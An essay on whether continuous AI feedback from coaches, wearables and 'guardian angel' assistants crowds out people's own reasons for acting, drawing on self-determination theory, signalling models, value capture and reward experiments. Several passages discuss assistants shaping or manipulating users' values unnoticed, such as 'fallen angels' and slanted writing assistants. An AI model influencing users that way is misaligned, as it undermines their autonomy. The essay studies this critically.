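# Does AI feedback on daily life crowd out people's own reasons for acting?

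## What continuous AI feedback is and what it might displace

Continuous AI feedback is ongoing comment by an AI system on a person's daily life, such as how they sleep, exercise, spend money, write, or treat the people close to them. Much of it is unprompted. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have studied whether outside inducements or judgments can weaken a person's existing reasons for doing something, an effect known as crowding out. AI assistants raise the same question about ordinary life, where their judgments may continue all day.

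For example, a person might run in the evening because they enjoy it and phone their sister on Sundays because they care about her. An assistant linked to their watch, calendar and messages begins to score and comment on both. After a run, it reports that their pace was 4% slower than planned. On Sunday night, it notes that the call lasted nine minutes, less than usual, and suggests a longer one next week. The worry is how a year of such comments, even polite and accurate ones, would affect the person's runs and calls.

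### How close the example is to current products

Companies already sell AI feedback on running. Google released its Health Coach worldwide in May 2026 as part of a $9.99 monthly subscription. It combines data on exercise, sleep, nutrition, location and weather with medical records, and sends users insights and nudges. WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, sends a plan each morning and a review each night. Its AI also starts conversations, such as by asking whether work stress is easing, though the company says it does this only when something warrants action. *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026) quotes a complaint about long messages that are obvious or outdated.

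Bee, a wearable from Amazon, comes close to the phone call example. It captures the wearer's conversations and combines them with email, calendar and health data. Its Daily Insights feature reports trends in how the wearer feels and "shifts in your relationships", then recommends personal goals. Amazon's description of the feature doesn't mention scores, so scoring the Sunday call would be a small further step.

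Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) goes further than any of these products. In this January research note, which it labels as rough, the research organisation Forethought describes a "guardian angel": always-on software that sits on top of a person's mail, chat, documents and phone, and steps in when they are about to do something risky, wasteful, unkind or out of line with the values they have stated. The design has three layers. The software takes in recent keystrokes and chats, changes to documents, the recipients of messages, existing relationships, pressure in the calendar and earlier commitments, and keeps this material on the device where possible. Classifiers then look for common pitfalls (ethical, reputational, legal, financial, interpersonal and to do with privacy) and for signs of a "hot state", such as fatigue or hurry, in which the person may decide badly. Finally the software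 picks a response to fit the severity and the context. It can

- do nothing;
- show a subtle visual cue, which the user may expand or ignore;
- ask gentle questions that prompt reflection;
- give an explicit warning with a detailed analysis;
- alert a trusted third party, if the user has chosen that option.

Suppose it is late on Sunday, and the runner is tired and has not called their sister. The software could stay silent, put a small mark beside the sister's name, ask whether the runner still wants to call tonight, or warn that this would be the third missed week. These responses add very different amounts of outside judgment to the reason the runner already had for calling. The runner could easily take a small mark as a reminder, while a message to a parent about the missed call would add shame.

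Forethought recognises the danger and says the software should optimise "for endorsement later, not momentary impulse". It warns of close relatives, "fallen angels", that constrain or manipulate people's choices. It also concedes that users may find a guardian angel paternalistic, or annoying until it becomes very reliable. Forethought thinks no part of the software is obviously out of reach today, although building the whole would be a major project.

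### Kinds of reason for acting

Research in this area most often describes the reasons such a system might displace using terms from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable, as with the evening run. It calls all other motivation extrinsic, meaning that the person acts for an outcome separate from the activity.

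The Sunday call therefore counts as extrinsic so far as the runner makes it out of care and would make it even when the conversation is dull. That is an odd label for affection, but Ryan and Deci argue that there are different kinds of extrinsic motivation. One pupil might do homework only because he fears his parents' sanctions, while another does it because she believes it is valuable for her chosen career. Both act for a separate outcome, but only the second pupil endorses the reason. A self-endorsed value is something a person cares about and, on reflection, accepts as a reason for acting, whether or not acting on it is enjoyable.

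Deci and Ryan (2008) draw the important boundary between autonomous motivation, in which people act with a full sense of volition and choice, and controlled motivation, in which they feel pressure towards particular outcomes. Interest and self-endorsed values are both autonomous, so this is not the boundary between fun and duty. Acting for rewards or approval, or to avoid punishment, guilt or shame, is controlled. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (Ryan and Deci, 2020) distinguishes five types of motivation within this range, and the table applies them to the run and the call.

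| Type | Why the person runs | Why the person phones | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| External regulation | To earn a badge | To stop the assistant's reminders | Controlled |
| Introjected regulation | To avoid shame at a low score | To avoid feeling like a bad sibling | Controlled |
| Identified regulation | Because they think fitness matters | Because they think keeping in touch matters | Autonomous |
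| Integrated regulation | Because fitness fits with the rest of what they value | Because closeness to family is part of who they are | Autonomous |
| Intrinsic motivation | Because they enjoy running | Because they enjoy talking to her | Autonomous |

Introjected regulation is the easiest type to overlook. The pressure comes from self-esteem that depends on the result, so people can feel it even when nobody else is present. A runner could still feel pressure from an assistant's score long after putting the phone away.

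Some evidence supports the order of the rows. In a 1989 study that Ryan and Deci summarise, Ryan and James Connell asked primary-school children why they did things such as homework, and found that types of reason close together in the order tended to correlate more strongly than types far apart. Movement towards the autonomous end is called internalisation, and it means that a person comes to endorse a reason that began outside them. Internalisation does not turn the reason into enjoyment, so a person may come to accept wholeheartedly that running is good for them and still dislike it.

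Most acts also have several motives at once, as Ryan and Deci stress in the later article. The runner can enjoy the run, believe it is worthwhile and want the badge. Adding a badge therefore crowds out the earlier reasons only if it weakens at least one of them.

### Three possible losses

The simplest loss is enjoyment. The runner now notices the pace instead of the light and the rhythm of the run. Running becomes less interesting, and they feel less like going on a free evening.

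Feedback can also leave a habit intact but change the reason for it. The runner still calls every Sunday, perhaps more punctually than before, but now does so because a missed call would spoil the weekly summary. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) describe a similar case, a student who worked hard and was not directly coerced, but who studied dutifully, without the sense of doing it for herself. An activity log would not reveal the problem in either case. Self-determination theory allows for this change. Ryan and Deci wrote in 2000 that someone who had come to see an activity as worthwhile could stop seeing it that way if their mentor was controlling, and then do it only because of outside demands.

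The remaining possibility is that the person's values change, which is less clearly a loss. Suppose the runner comes to believe, sincerely and without guilt, that being a good sibling means twenty minutes of contact a week. They now act on a value they endorse, so a questionnaire about autonomous motivation would not detect a problem. Forethought's standard of later endorsement would not detect one either, because the person would judge the change by their new values. But people take on values from parents, teachers and friends all their lives, and Ryan and Deci regard internalisation as part of healthy development. If a coach persuades someone to take sleep seriously, that person has arguably gained. In Ryan and Deci's account, a value becomes fully a person's own through self-examination, when they bring it into line with their other values and needs. That seems a reasonable way to distinguish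 persuasion from displacement, although self-examination is much harder to observe than behaviour such as exercise.

Any of these changes can happen without the others, so each needs its own measure. To measure enjoyment, researchers can watch what people do when they are free to stop, and ask how interesting they find the activity. To detect a change in reasons, they have to ask people why they act, then see what happens when the score is removed. To detect a change in values, they need a record of what the person cared about before using the assistant.

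The difference also limits how far older findings apply. Ryan and Deci note that cognitive evaluation theory, the part of self-determination theory that predicts how feedback affects intrinsic motivation, applies only to activities that the person finds at least somewhat interesting. Experiments with enjoyable puzzles are therefore fairly relevant to the run, but much less relevant to a phone call that someone makes out of care.

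### How researchers measure motivation

The standard behavioural test is the free-choice measure, which goes back to Deci's 1971 experiments. Participants work on a task under some condition, such as with or without a reward. The experimenter then tells them the task is over and leaves them alone with it and a few distractions. If they believe nobody is checking and have no other outside reason to return to the task, the time they spend on it indicates how interesting they find it. *Intrinsic motivation in virtual assistant interaction for fostering spontaneous interactions* applied the method to a virtual assistant. The experimenters led participants to think that observation had ended, then counted how often they addressed the assistant over the next five minutes.

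However, freely returning to a task does not always show intrinsic motivation. *Ego-involved persistence* (1991) reports three experiments that compared people whose self-esteem depended on how well they did at a task with people who were simply absorbed in it. After positive feedback, the ego-involved participants returned to the task less than the others did. They returned to it more when the feedback did not confirm that they had done well, or when they got none, but without the interest, enjoyment and sense of choice that usually accompany intrinsic motivation. A runner who goes out again after a poor score may likewise be trying to restore their self-esteem.

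Researchers therefore use self-reports alongside the free-choice measure. The usual one is the Intrinsic Motivation Inventory, in which people rate statements from 1 ("not at all true") to 7 ("very true"). *Increasing motivation and well-being among medical students using curricular self-experience group sessions* gives typical items, such as "I felt that it was my choice to do the task" for perceived choice and "I felt tense while doing the task" for pressure. Studies of internalisation use a separate scale for value and usefulness, which is more relevant to the phone call than any question about fun. However, *A Comparative Analysis of Sustainable Design Tools for Product Redesign*, which used both the enjoyment and value scales, cautions that self-reported motivation correlates only modestly with behaviour.

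The free-choice measure works only if people believe that nothing is checking on them, which is hard to believe while wearing an always-on assistant, so the device must be off. This is one reason for the withdrawal test, in which researchers stop the feedback and check whether behaviour and interest last. The test needs a baseline from before the feedback began and, ideally, a comparison group that never had it, since people also tire of running for other reasons. If the runner's interest falls below both the baseline and the comparison group's, the feedback has probably crowded something out. Psychologists call such a loss of interest in an enjoyable activity the overjustification effect when it results from an expected reward rather than a comment. A return to the baseline suggests that the feedback gave a temporary boost and did no lasting harm. Behaviour that stays above the baseline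 may reflect internalisation, but it may equally reflect habit or lingering guilt, so researchers still have to ask people for their reasons.

To compare results across studies that used different tasks and scales, researchers convert them into an effect size. The commonest is *d*, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

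Suppose people who have had an AI coach spend 4 minutes of a free period on the treadmill, people without one spend 5, and the standard deviation is 2 minutes. Then *d* = (4 − 5) / 2 = −0.5, and the minus sign means the coached group spent less time on the treadmill.

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that an intervention that reliably cut suicides with a *d* of only 0.1 would matter a great deal. It often helps to turn *d* into a probability, which *Not normal*, a simulation study, defines as the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. If scores in both groups are bell-shaped with equal spread, this chance is Φ(|*d*|/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. According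 to *Investigative Interviewing Research*, a *d* of 0.5 gives a chance of 63.8%, compared with 50% for no effect, and the two groups overlap by about 80%. The same formula gives roughly 56% for a *d* of 0.2 and 71% for 0.8.

Free-choice times often don't follow a bell curve, though. In *Diminished neural responses predict enhanced intrinsic motivation and sensitivity to external incentive*, 43 people could spend a free period on word problems or on something else. Twenty of them spent an average of 90% of the time on the problems, and the other 23 spent an average of 11%. When people split like this, a *d* of −0.5 could mean that about a quarter of the participants gave the task up and the rest did not change, rather than that everyone's interest dropped a little.

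## How outside judgment could displace a person's reasons

The free-choice measure and the withdrawal test can show that a runner has lost interest after a year with an assistant, but not why. Psychologists have suggested that the assistant's comments feel like pressure, or that people look back on all the prompting and conclude that they were never keen. In an economic model, the runner takes the prompting as a clue to something the assistant knows. According to a recent philosophical account, a score can itself become what the person cares about. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same runner, but they lead to different expectations about praise, old habits and the Sunday call.

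### Feedback as pressure or as news

Early studies found that tangible rewards lowered people's interest in a task while verbal rewards raised it, as Gagné and Deci recount in *Self determination theory & work motivation* (2005). Psychologists had assumed that a reward would add to the interest people already had. Cognitive evaluation theory began as an attempt to explain why the two kinds of reward had opposite effects.

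The theory starts from the meaning a person gives to an event, which Deci and Ryan (1987) call its functional significance in *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*. Feedback is controlling if a runner takes it as pressure towards a particular result. It then weakens their sense of acting by choice, and their interest falls. Feedback is informational if they take it as news of how they are doing. Good news strengthens their sense of competence, which raises their interest only if they also feel that running is their own choice. Other feedback convinces people that they can't reliably get the result they want, and they may then stop trying.

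The same feedback can therefore have opposite effects. "Your pace was 4% slower than planned" is useful to a runner who wrote the plan and wanted to know, though it may still lower their confidence. If the assistant wrote the plan, the runner may take the same words as a reprimand. "You held an even pace up the last hill" should raise the runner's interest, unless they hear it as an instruction to do the same on the next run.

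Cognitive evaluation theory barely covers a phone call made out of care, but Deci and Ryan's broader idea of autonomy does apply to it. They argue that a patient who follows a therapist's suggestion out of deference acts intentionally, but not autonomously until the patient grasps the suggestion as their own solution. A runner who talks for longer next Sunday because the assistant recommended it is in the same position. The theory predicts that repeated suggestions that feel like pressure will replace care with guilt as the reason for phoning.

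The theory risks being circular. Deci and Ryan propose that an event's effect on intrinsic motivation can be a criterion for classing it as controlling or supportive. Used that way, the theory can't be proved wrong, because any comment that lowered interest would count as controlling. A fair test has to classify comments before measuring interest, by varying their wording or asking people how pressured they feel.

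### Inferring motives from the inducement

Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in the 1960s, suggests how this could happen even when a person feels no pressure. It holds that people often lack a clear inner view of why they act, so they infer their reasons much as an onlooker would, from what they did and the circumstances. A runner who went out on Tuesday after two reminders and the promise of a badge may see those as enough to explain the run. They may then conclude that they don't like running all that much and stay in on the next free evening.

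Bénabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, derive a version of this displacement from imperfect memory. Suppose people can recall what they chose and what inducements they had, but not how the activity felt. Someone halfway through writing a book or preparing for a marathon may wonder why they are doing it. They recall that they took it on despite poor financial incentives, infer that earlier projects must have been satisfying, and carry on. A runner whose log shows a reminder before every run lacks this evidence that running was satisfying.

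On this account, an inducement does harm if the person notices and remembers it, however gently the assistant words it. A bossy prompt that a runner forgets should do no harm. Unexpected praise after a run should also be harmless, since it can't have been the reason for going, but praise the runner has come to expect could be the reason. Assistants that keep a visible history of their reminders would make these inducements unusually hard to forget.

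With the call, the harm might be to how the runner sees themselves. AcaWiki's *Incentives and prosocial behavior* summarises a later model by Bénabou and Tirole, in which people do good partly for reputation and partly for "self-signalling", the satisfaction of seeing themselves as good. Phoning a sister ninety seconds after a notification is weaker evidence of being a caring sibling than phoning her unprompted, even if the runner was about to call anyway.

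### Prompting as a clue to what the assistant knows

Bénabou and Tirole's main model concerns inferences about someone else's motives. An agent, such as a child or an employee, has to decide whether a task is worth the effort without fully knowing how hard or enjoyable it will be. A principal, such as a parent or a manager, wants the agent to do it and has better information. The principal first offers a reward, help, supervision or encouragement, and the agent then asks why the principal thought this was necessary.

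In the model's notation, the agent makes the effort when

θ(*V* + *b*) ≥ *ĉ*

where θ is the chance of success, *V* is what success is worth to the agent in itself, *b* is the added reward and *ĉ* is the agent's estimate of the cost. If the agent knew the true cost, a larger *b* could only help. But a principal who knows that the task is unpleasant will worry that the agent has heard so too, and therefore has more reason to offer a large reward. A sensible agent raises *ĉ* on seeing a large *b*. Bénabou and Tirole prove that in equilibrium, when each side responds as well as it can to the other, larger rewards do make effort more likely at the time. Principals offer them for less attractive tasks, however, and the agent thinks less of the task afterwards.

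The unknown can equally be the worth of the task, as in the following example, whose numbers are invented. A run is worth 10 to the runner if running suits them and 2 if it is a chore, and it costs 6 in time and effort. They put the chance that it suits them at 0.7, so its expected worth is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6

and they run. Then the assistant starts prompting them all day. They take this as a sign that running is a chore, and the probability falls to 0.4:

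0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2

This is too little to outweigh the drawbacks of running, so they now run only while the assistant's approval adds at least 0.8. If approval is worth 1 to them, their exercise log looks the same as before. They stop running when the approval stops, even though a run is as pleasant as it ever was.

How much the runner should infer depends on whom the assistant prompts. Suppose it constantly prompts 70% of the people for whom running is a chore and 20% of those whom it suits. By Bayes' rule, the probability that running suits someone who gets the prompts is

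(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.4

If the same assistant stayed silent, the runner would be encouraged, and the probability that running suits them would rise to about 0.86. If the assistant prompts both groups equally, the runner learns nothing and the probability stays at 0.7. If it mainly prompts people whom running suits, a prompt is encouraging and strengthens the runner's interest, which economists call crowding in.

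Crowding out therefore needs two conditions in this model. The principal must know something that the agent doesn't, and must be more likely to offer the inducement when that information is unfavourable. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is why the hidden costs of rewards are less controversial in schools than at work. Children know little about their own aptitudes, whereas most employees get the same terms as everyone else in the same job, so the terms reveal little about them individually. A reminder that an app sends to every user at six o'clock is like a standard job contract, while a prompt based on a runner's heart rate, sleep and past failures is more like a teacher's private judgment. The model therefore implies that personalised prompts can do more damage than generic ones.

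Other kinds of intervention fit the same pattern. Generous help is discouraging if help matters most to weak performers, while handing over control usually signals confidence. The inference can also spread to related activities, so a runner might come to expect less of swimming. A threat that works while monitoring is effective can backfire when the person knows they won't be detected, as the runner might when their watch is charging. Bénabou and Tirole show that even a friend who cares only about the person's long-run welfare has the same incentive to manage that person's beliefs.

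Praise is less likely than a promised reward to displace a person's own reasons for acting. When someone gives recognition that was neither required nor expected, the recipient can infer that they performed well or that the task was hard. But a teacher who compliments every pupil loses credibility, and an assistant that calls every run great would presumably lose it too.

The model is consistent with more than one effect on the call. The runner might read a suggestion to phone for longer as a sign that they are a poor sibling, or as a sign that their sister needs them, which would make the call seem more worthwhile. Neither reading would probably affect the runner much, because someone who has known their sister for thirty years has little to learn about her from an assistant.

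The model assumes fully rational agents. Bénabou and Tirole concede that nobody computes such equilibria, but reply that people are quite good at detecting the motives of those they deal with. Whether people also look for motives in software is a separate question. In the model, principals offer the strongest inducements to the people least likely to act, so prompts can correlate with inactivity in usage records even where every prompt helps.

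### A metric that takes over

Bénabou and Tirole also mention a simpler explanation from the psychologists John Condry and James Chambers, which is that rewards draw attention away from the activity and towards its product. People paid to solve problems in experiments tend to choose easier ones. A runner scored on pace might likewise choose flat routes.

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a more thorough change of this kind. A relative of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

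Value capture, as he defines it, begins with a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. The person then encounters an explicit version of one of those values in their surroundings, typically simplified or expressed in numbers. That version comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life, without their adapting it to their own circumstances. This counts as value capture whether or not the person consented, and many people buy a tracker because they want to adopt its targets.

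Using a number doesn't by itself amount to capture. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy might aim for a step count for a few months, then ask whether their body feels better, and drop the target if it doesn't. Nguyen regards this as controlled use of a proxy, because the person still judges the target by the richer value. He also distinguishes wholesale capture, in which people describe their values differently, from application capture, in which they describe their values the same way but judge success by the metric. Application capture is the more likely danger for the call. The runner would still say that they love their sister, and mean it, but would judge a good week by the minutes.

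These predictions differ from those of the other theories. A runner captured by a score may be as motivated as ever, run more than before, and enjoy watching the score rise. But they may also drop the hilly trail they used to love and stop running with a slower friend. On Sunday calls, they might keep their sister talking after she wants to go, or they might feel they had failed in a week when they helped her move house but didn't phone. Neither the free-choice measure nor a questionnaire about values would detect these changes. Researchers would need to offer choices in which the metric and the original value favor different options.

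Nguyen considers capture well documented and relies on a study of American law school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings, applicants compared schools' different missions with what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most assumed that the highest-ranked school was the best. This was partly prudent, since employers read the rankings too. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a clearer case, because governments became eager to climb it although no concrete rewards depended on their position. Nguyen offers only anecdotes about wearables, including some from people who told him they had forgotten why they started wearing the device.

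Nguyen objects to value capture because standard values fit individuals badly. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people improve their values by living with them and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the usual difficulty scale and was miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control, and began to come home feeling restored. Someone who has taken their values from a metric does not make this kind of adjustment.

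The argument is harder to apply to AI assistants, because they don't have to give everyone the same measure. An assistant could restate the runner's goals in the runner's own words and revise them every week. That would address the complaint about standardisation, but the assistant would then be tailoring the goals, which Nguyen wants people to do for themselves.

### What makes a reason one's own

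Suppose someone has never thought much about sleep. Their AI assistant mentions it when they ask about headaches, again when they describe a bad meeting, and again after they snap at their partner. A year later, they leave parties at ten and sincerely say that sleep is one of the things they value most.

For Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, a person's wish to sleep well is their own if they reflect on it and wholeheartedly endorse it, wherever it came from. This fits the way people normally treat one another's convictions, and it does not require anyone to reconstruct the past. But the year of mentions may have shaped the reflection too, which is also the weakness of Forethought's test of later endorsement. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) calls such accounts static and objects that they assume the person formed their present values authentically.

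Historical accounts, which Buijsman and colleagues associate with John Christman, ask whether the process that formed a value alienates the person from who they are. Philosophers disagree about which processes pass this test. Buijsman and colleagues propose that the person must at least be able to become aware of the change, since otherwise they can't judge whether it suits their central commitments. The sleeper meets this condition if they noticed the repeated mentions and could say, "I care about this because it kept coming up, and I think it was right." If the topic came up in a hundred answers about other things and they believe they always felt this way, they probably don't meet it. The condition may be too strict, because few adults could say when they came to value punctuality or kindness, and most would not disown either for that reason.

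Relational accounts start from the fact that people acquire and maintain their values among others. A spouse who kept bringing up sleep for a year could have had the same effect, and hardly anyone would call the result inauthentic. Nguyen reports that an earlier version of his paper treated value capture as a violation of autonomy, and that he dropped the argument after reading this literature, particularly its feminist critics. A relational view examines the relationship. The spouse shares the bedroom, has to put up with the sleeper's irritation, and can lose the argument. An assistant faces no such consequences and may be making the same point to millions of people. The relationship might still be acceptable on this view if the sleeper can argue back and change what the assistant does.

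Nguyen's own test differs from all three accounts because he asks whether the person has fitted the value to their life. Someone who decides to get enough sleep to be good company at breakfast, but still stays out late for old friends, has done so. Someone who aims for a sleep score of 85 has not, even if they endorse the target and know exactly where it came from.

Buijsman and colleagues also narrow the question to domain-specific autonomy, meaning self-government within one area of skill or activity. It consists of the competence to make informed judgments in that area and the ability to form one's own values there. They argue that AI support can bias how a person forms values in one area without affecting the rest of their life. People consult a system when they are uncertain and therefore open to influence. They adopt its bias without noticing, and repeated use strengthens the effect.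 Such a change would be harder to reverse than the loss of a skill, because the person now holds inconsistent values and may be unable to tell which ones to restore.

Buijsman and colleagues present the slow drift of values as a hypothesis, and the evidence they cite is suggestive but doesn't establish it. In one experiment, people who had worked with a biased AI on a medical image task kept making its errors when they later worked without it. In another, a slanted writing assistant shifted people's stated opinions, mostly without their noticing. Both experiments measured errors or opinions soon after use rather than gradual changes in values. Domains are also hard to keep separate in daily life, since someone who puts sleep first necessarily gives late dinners with friends a lower priority.

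### Whose values the assistant should serve

These disputes become a design problem once an assistant tries to help people live by their own values. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) calls this the Anchoring Problem, which is unrelated to anchoring bias. An assistant can "chase the horizon" by adjusting to whatever the user values now, or "drop anchor" by holding to the values the user began with. With the sleeper, an assistant that chases the horizon would serve a preference it helped create, while an anchored one would keep urging them to attend dinners they no longer want.

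The philosopher Benjamin Lang imagines an assistant that models both who its user is and who they hope to become, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. This becomes difficult when the user rejects the assistant's picture of them. If a runner says, "I don't care about my pace any more," perhaps they never did and the assistant's model was wrong, or perhaps their values have changed. They may also still care but be making an excuse after a lazy month, a case philosophers discuss as akrasia, or weakness of will. The assistant would indulge excuses if it always deferred to the user, and block real change if it never did.

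Lang proposes "co-reasoning", a continuing discussion in which both sides have to give reasons. The assistant might ask what the runner felt when it last mentioned pace, and whether the runner has met similar demands before. The runner has to support the claim that their value has changed, but doesn't have to defend the new value. An abrupt, unexplained change needs more support than a small one. If the discussion settles nothing, the assistant leaves its models unchanged and waits.

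One of Lang's diagnostic signs looks unreliable for a system that comments all day. He suggests that feeling you have betrayed your integrity is a sign of weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old value is a sign of real change. But introjected regulation also produces guilt. An assistant that has spent months making the runner feel bad about slow runs could take the resulting guilt as proof that the runner still cares about pace.

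The philosopher Matthieu Queloz raised a related objection, which Lang quotes in his reply, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025). In an argument about what the user really values, the assistant can always point out that the user felt differently "on these 132 prior occasions", and few people could match its recall. Lang accepts this but sees no harm in it. He argues that strong evidence should be hard to resist, and that the user would be in the same position if thirty friends and relatives all remembered the same thing. The comparison works only if the evidence is independent of the assistant. If the assistant prompted the runner before most of those 132 occasions, the record partly measures the assistant's influence.

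Lang calls the wider danger the Interference Problem, in which an assistant shapes the values it is supposed to describe. He expects it to be worst for isolated or impressionable people who consult the assistant constantly. He replies that all advice influences people and that users can choose how strongly their assistant influences them, with restraint as the default. That choice protects people only if they make it before the assistant begins to influence them.

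### Where evidence could decide

No experiment can settle whether endorsement, history or relationships make a value one's own, but experiments can show whether people noticed a change and whether they still accept it after learning its cause. The four mechanisms are easier to test because they imply different observable results. The table shows what each implies for the run.

| Situation | Cognitive evaluation theory | Self-perception | Signalling model | Value capture |
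|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected praise after a good run | Interest rises, unless the praise feels like pressure | Little change | Interest rises if the praise is selective | Little change unless the praise refers to a score |
| The runner learns that a lottery decides who gets prompts | Interest still falls if the prompts feel like pressure | Interest still falls | No fall | A score in the prompts can still take over |
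| The runner has loved running for ten years | No protection from interest alone | Protection while they remember the enjoyment | Strong protection | Little protection |

The lottery would be the best test of the signalling model. A random prompt carries no information about the runner, so anyone who understands how the lottery works should ignore it. If their interest falls as much as that of people who believe the assistant singled them out, what people infer about the assistant's knowledge can't be the main cause.

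In the signalling model, with the invented figures above, anyone who starts out more than about 78% sure that running suits them keeps running without approval. Someone who starts out 95% sure is still about 84% sure after the prompts, and values a run at roughly 8.8, above the 6 needed to make it worthwhile. In Nguyen's account, long-held values have no such protection, since he allows that a metric can replace them. The friends with the Fitbits, for example, presumably liked dinner before they owned the devices. Researchers could compare new and experienced runners after a period of scoring, provided they record which routes and companions people choose as well as how often they run.

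Praise should distinguish the theories less clearly, because most of them predict that it can help under some conditions. To tell them apart, researchers can compare praise that people have come to expect with the same words given unexpectedly. Self-perception theory predicts harm only from expected praise, whereas cognitive evaluation theory predicts harm from either kind if it feels like pressure.

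## Laboratory and field experiments on rewards, praise and being watched

Experiments on crowding out began with money. Behaviourists, who dominated psychology around 1970, explained what people do by the external rewards and punishments that follow. They expected people to do more of an activity while they were paid for it, then return to their earlier level when the pay stopped. Edward Deci, then a doctoral student, predicted that people who already liked the activity would end up below that level. There were hints of this in animals. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) cites primate studies from 1950 in which rewards disrupted spontaneous activities such as play and exploration.

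### Payment for puzzles and headlines

Deci published three experiments in 1971 under the title *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*. In the first, 24 students worked on Soma, a puzzle whose blocks fit together into many shapes, in three sessions on different days. Deci took the free-choice measure during an eight-minute break partway through each session, when students could read magazines instead of working on the puzzles.

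Deci paid one group $1 for each puzzle they solved in the second session, then told them that the budget would not cover the third. The other group was never paid. Between the first session and the third, the time the paid group spent on puzzles during the break fell, while the unpaid group's time rose. Lavorata's *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* puts the difference between the two changes at 77.6 seconds, about a sixth of the break.

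Lavorata calls the drop significant, but Deci's long-standing collaborator Richard Ryan and his colleagues say it was only marginally significant. They concede that the paper would very likely not be published today. The main problem is the small sample. An experiment with 12 people in each of two groups has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of *d* = 0.5 at the 5% significance level. It would need about 64 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance.

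Deci's second experiment took place at a college newspaper, where two teams of four students wrote headlines on separate shifts. After four weeks of ordinary work, one team earned 50 cents a headline for three weeks, then was told that the money had run out. The experimenter, who both teams thought was a supervisor, secretly timed their work throughout, and again for two weeks the next semester. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team improved little after the payments stopped and its members tended to miss work more often.

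This experiment is closer to ordinary life than a laboratory puzzle, because the students were already writing headlines every week. However, there were only two teams, so a falling-out within one could have produced the whole difference. Speed is also a doubtful sign of interest, since someone who enjoys writing headlines may take longer over them.

In 1972 Deci simplified the laboratory design by assigning students to conditions at random, running a single session and putting the free period at the end. In the earlier version, students might have carried on during the break because they thought they were supposed to. Again, students paid for solving puzzles spent less time on them afterwards, but students paid just for turning up did not. By analogy, a flat discount for owning a running watch should harm a runner's interest less than a payment for every run.

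### Expected and unexpected awards

In a 1973 experiment that made the overjustification effect famous, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett gave nursery children drawing materials. They promised one group a "good player award" for drawing, gave a second group the same award as a surprise, and gave a third group no award. Days later, they put the materials out again and watched how much the children chose to use them. The children who had been promised the award now drew less than they had before the experiment. The other two groups showed no significant change.

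Children who got the surprise award also drew for an adult in an unusual session and went home with an award, but they did not lose interest in drawing. This rules out the explanations that the session tired children of drawing or that receiving an award spoiled it for them. Only the promised group knew about the award while they were drawing, so it could become their reason for doing so. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, give the same explanation. Self-perception theory also predicts this result, so the experiment does not help to choose between it and cognitive evaluation theory.

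A running app could surprise its user with a badge in the same way, but probably not for long, because after three or four badges the runner would start to expect them.

Kou Murayama and colleagues used the same comparison in 2010 with adults in Japan, who played a stopwatch game in a brain scanner. Half of them knew they would earn money for successful attempts. The others received a comparable sum as a surprise at the end. In free periods outside the scanner, those who had expected the money played less. Ryan and colleagues add that in a second session, when nobody could earn anything, this group also showed less activity in brain areas that respond to reward. People with the lowest activity tended to play least in the free period. These results support a real loss of interest, although some of the change could be disappointment that the money had gone.

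### Payment for helping

Experiments with puzzles and drawing are weak evidence about the Sunday call, which the runner makes out of care. A 2008 experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello is more relevant. When an adult had dropped something or could not reach it, the toddlers they studied, who were 20 months old on average, spontaneously tried to help almost 90% of the time.

When a toddler helped, the adult either did not respond, said "thank you, that's really nice", or handed over a cube that operated a jingling toy and said "for this, you get a cube". Later, the children could help again, with no cube on offer. Those who had earned cubes helped less than those who had been thanked or had received no response.

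Payment can discourage adults from helping even while it is still available. The social researcher Richard Titmuss had suggested that paying for blood might reduce the supply of donors. A field experiment tested this by letting some people give blood without payment, offering others a small payment, and letting a third group choose between the payment and a gift of the same value to charity. The payment had no effect on the number of men who gave, but it almost halved the number of women. The number of women did not fall in the group with the charity option.

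The payment must therefore have removed more motivation than it added for the women. The effect of the charity option fits Bénabou and Tirole's account of self-signalling, because someone who gives the money away can still see the donation as generous. An assistant that awarded points for calling a sister might likewise make the call feel less like an act of affection. However, points are a much weaker inducement than cash, and it is unclear why only women responded to the payment.

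### Praise as information and as pressure

An AI coach mostly offers words, and Deci's third experiment in 1971 tested the effect of spoken praise. It repeated the puzzle sessions with another 24 students, using praise instead of money. Students who solved a puzzle heard that they had done very well and that many others had not finished it. Those who failed heard, "This was a very difficult one, and you were progressing very well with it." The praised students stayed as interested from the first session to the last, while the control group's interest declined.

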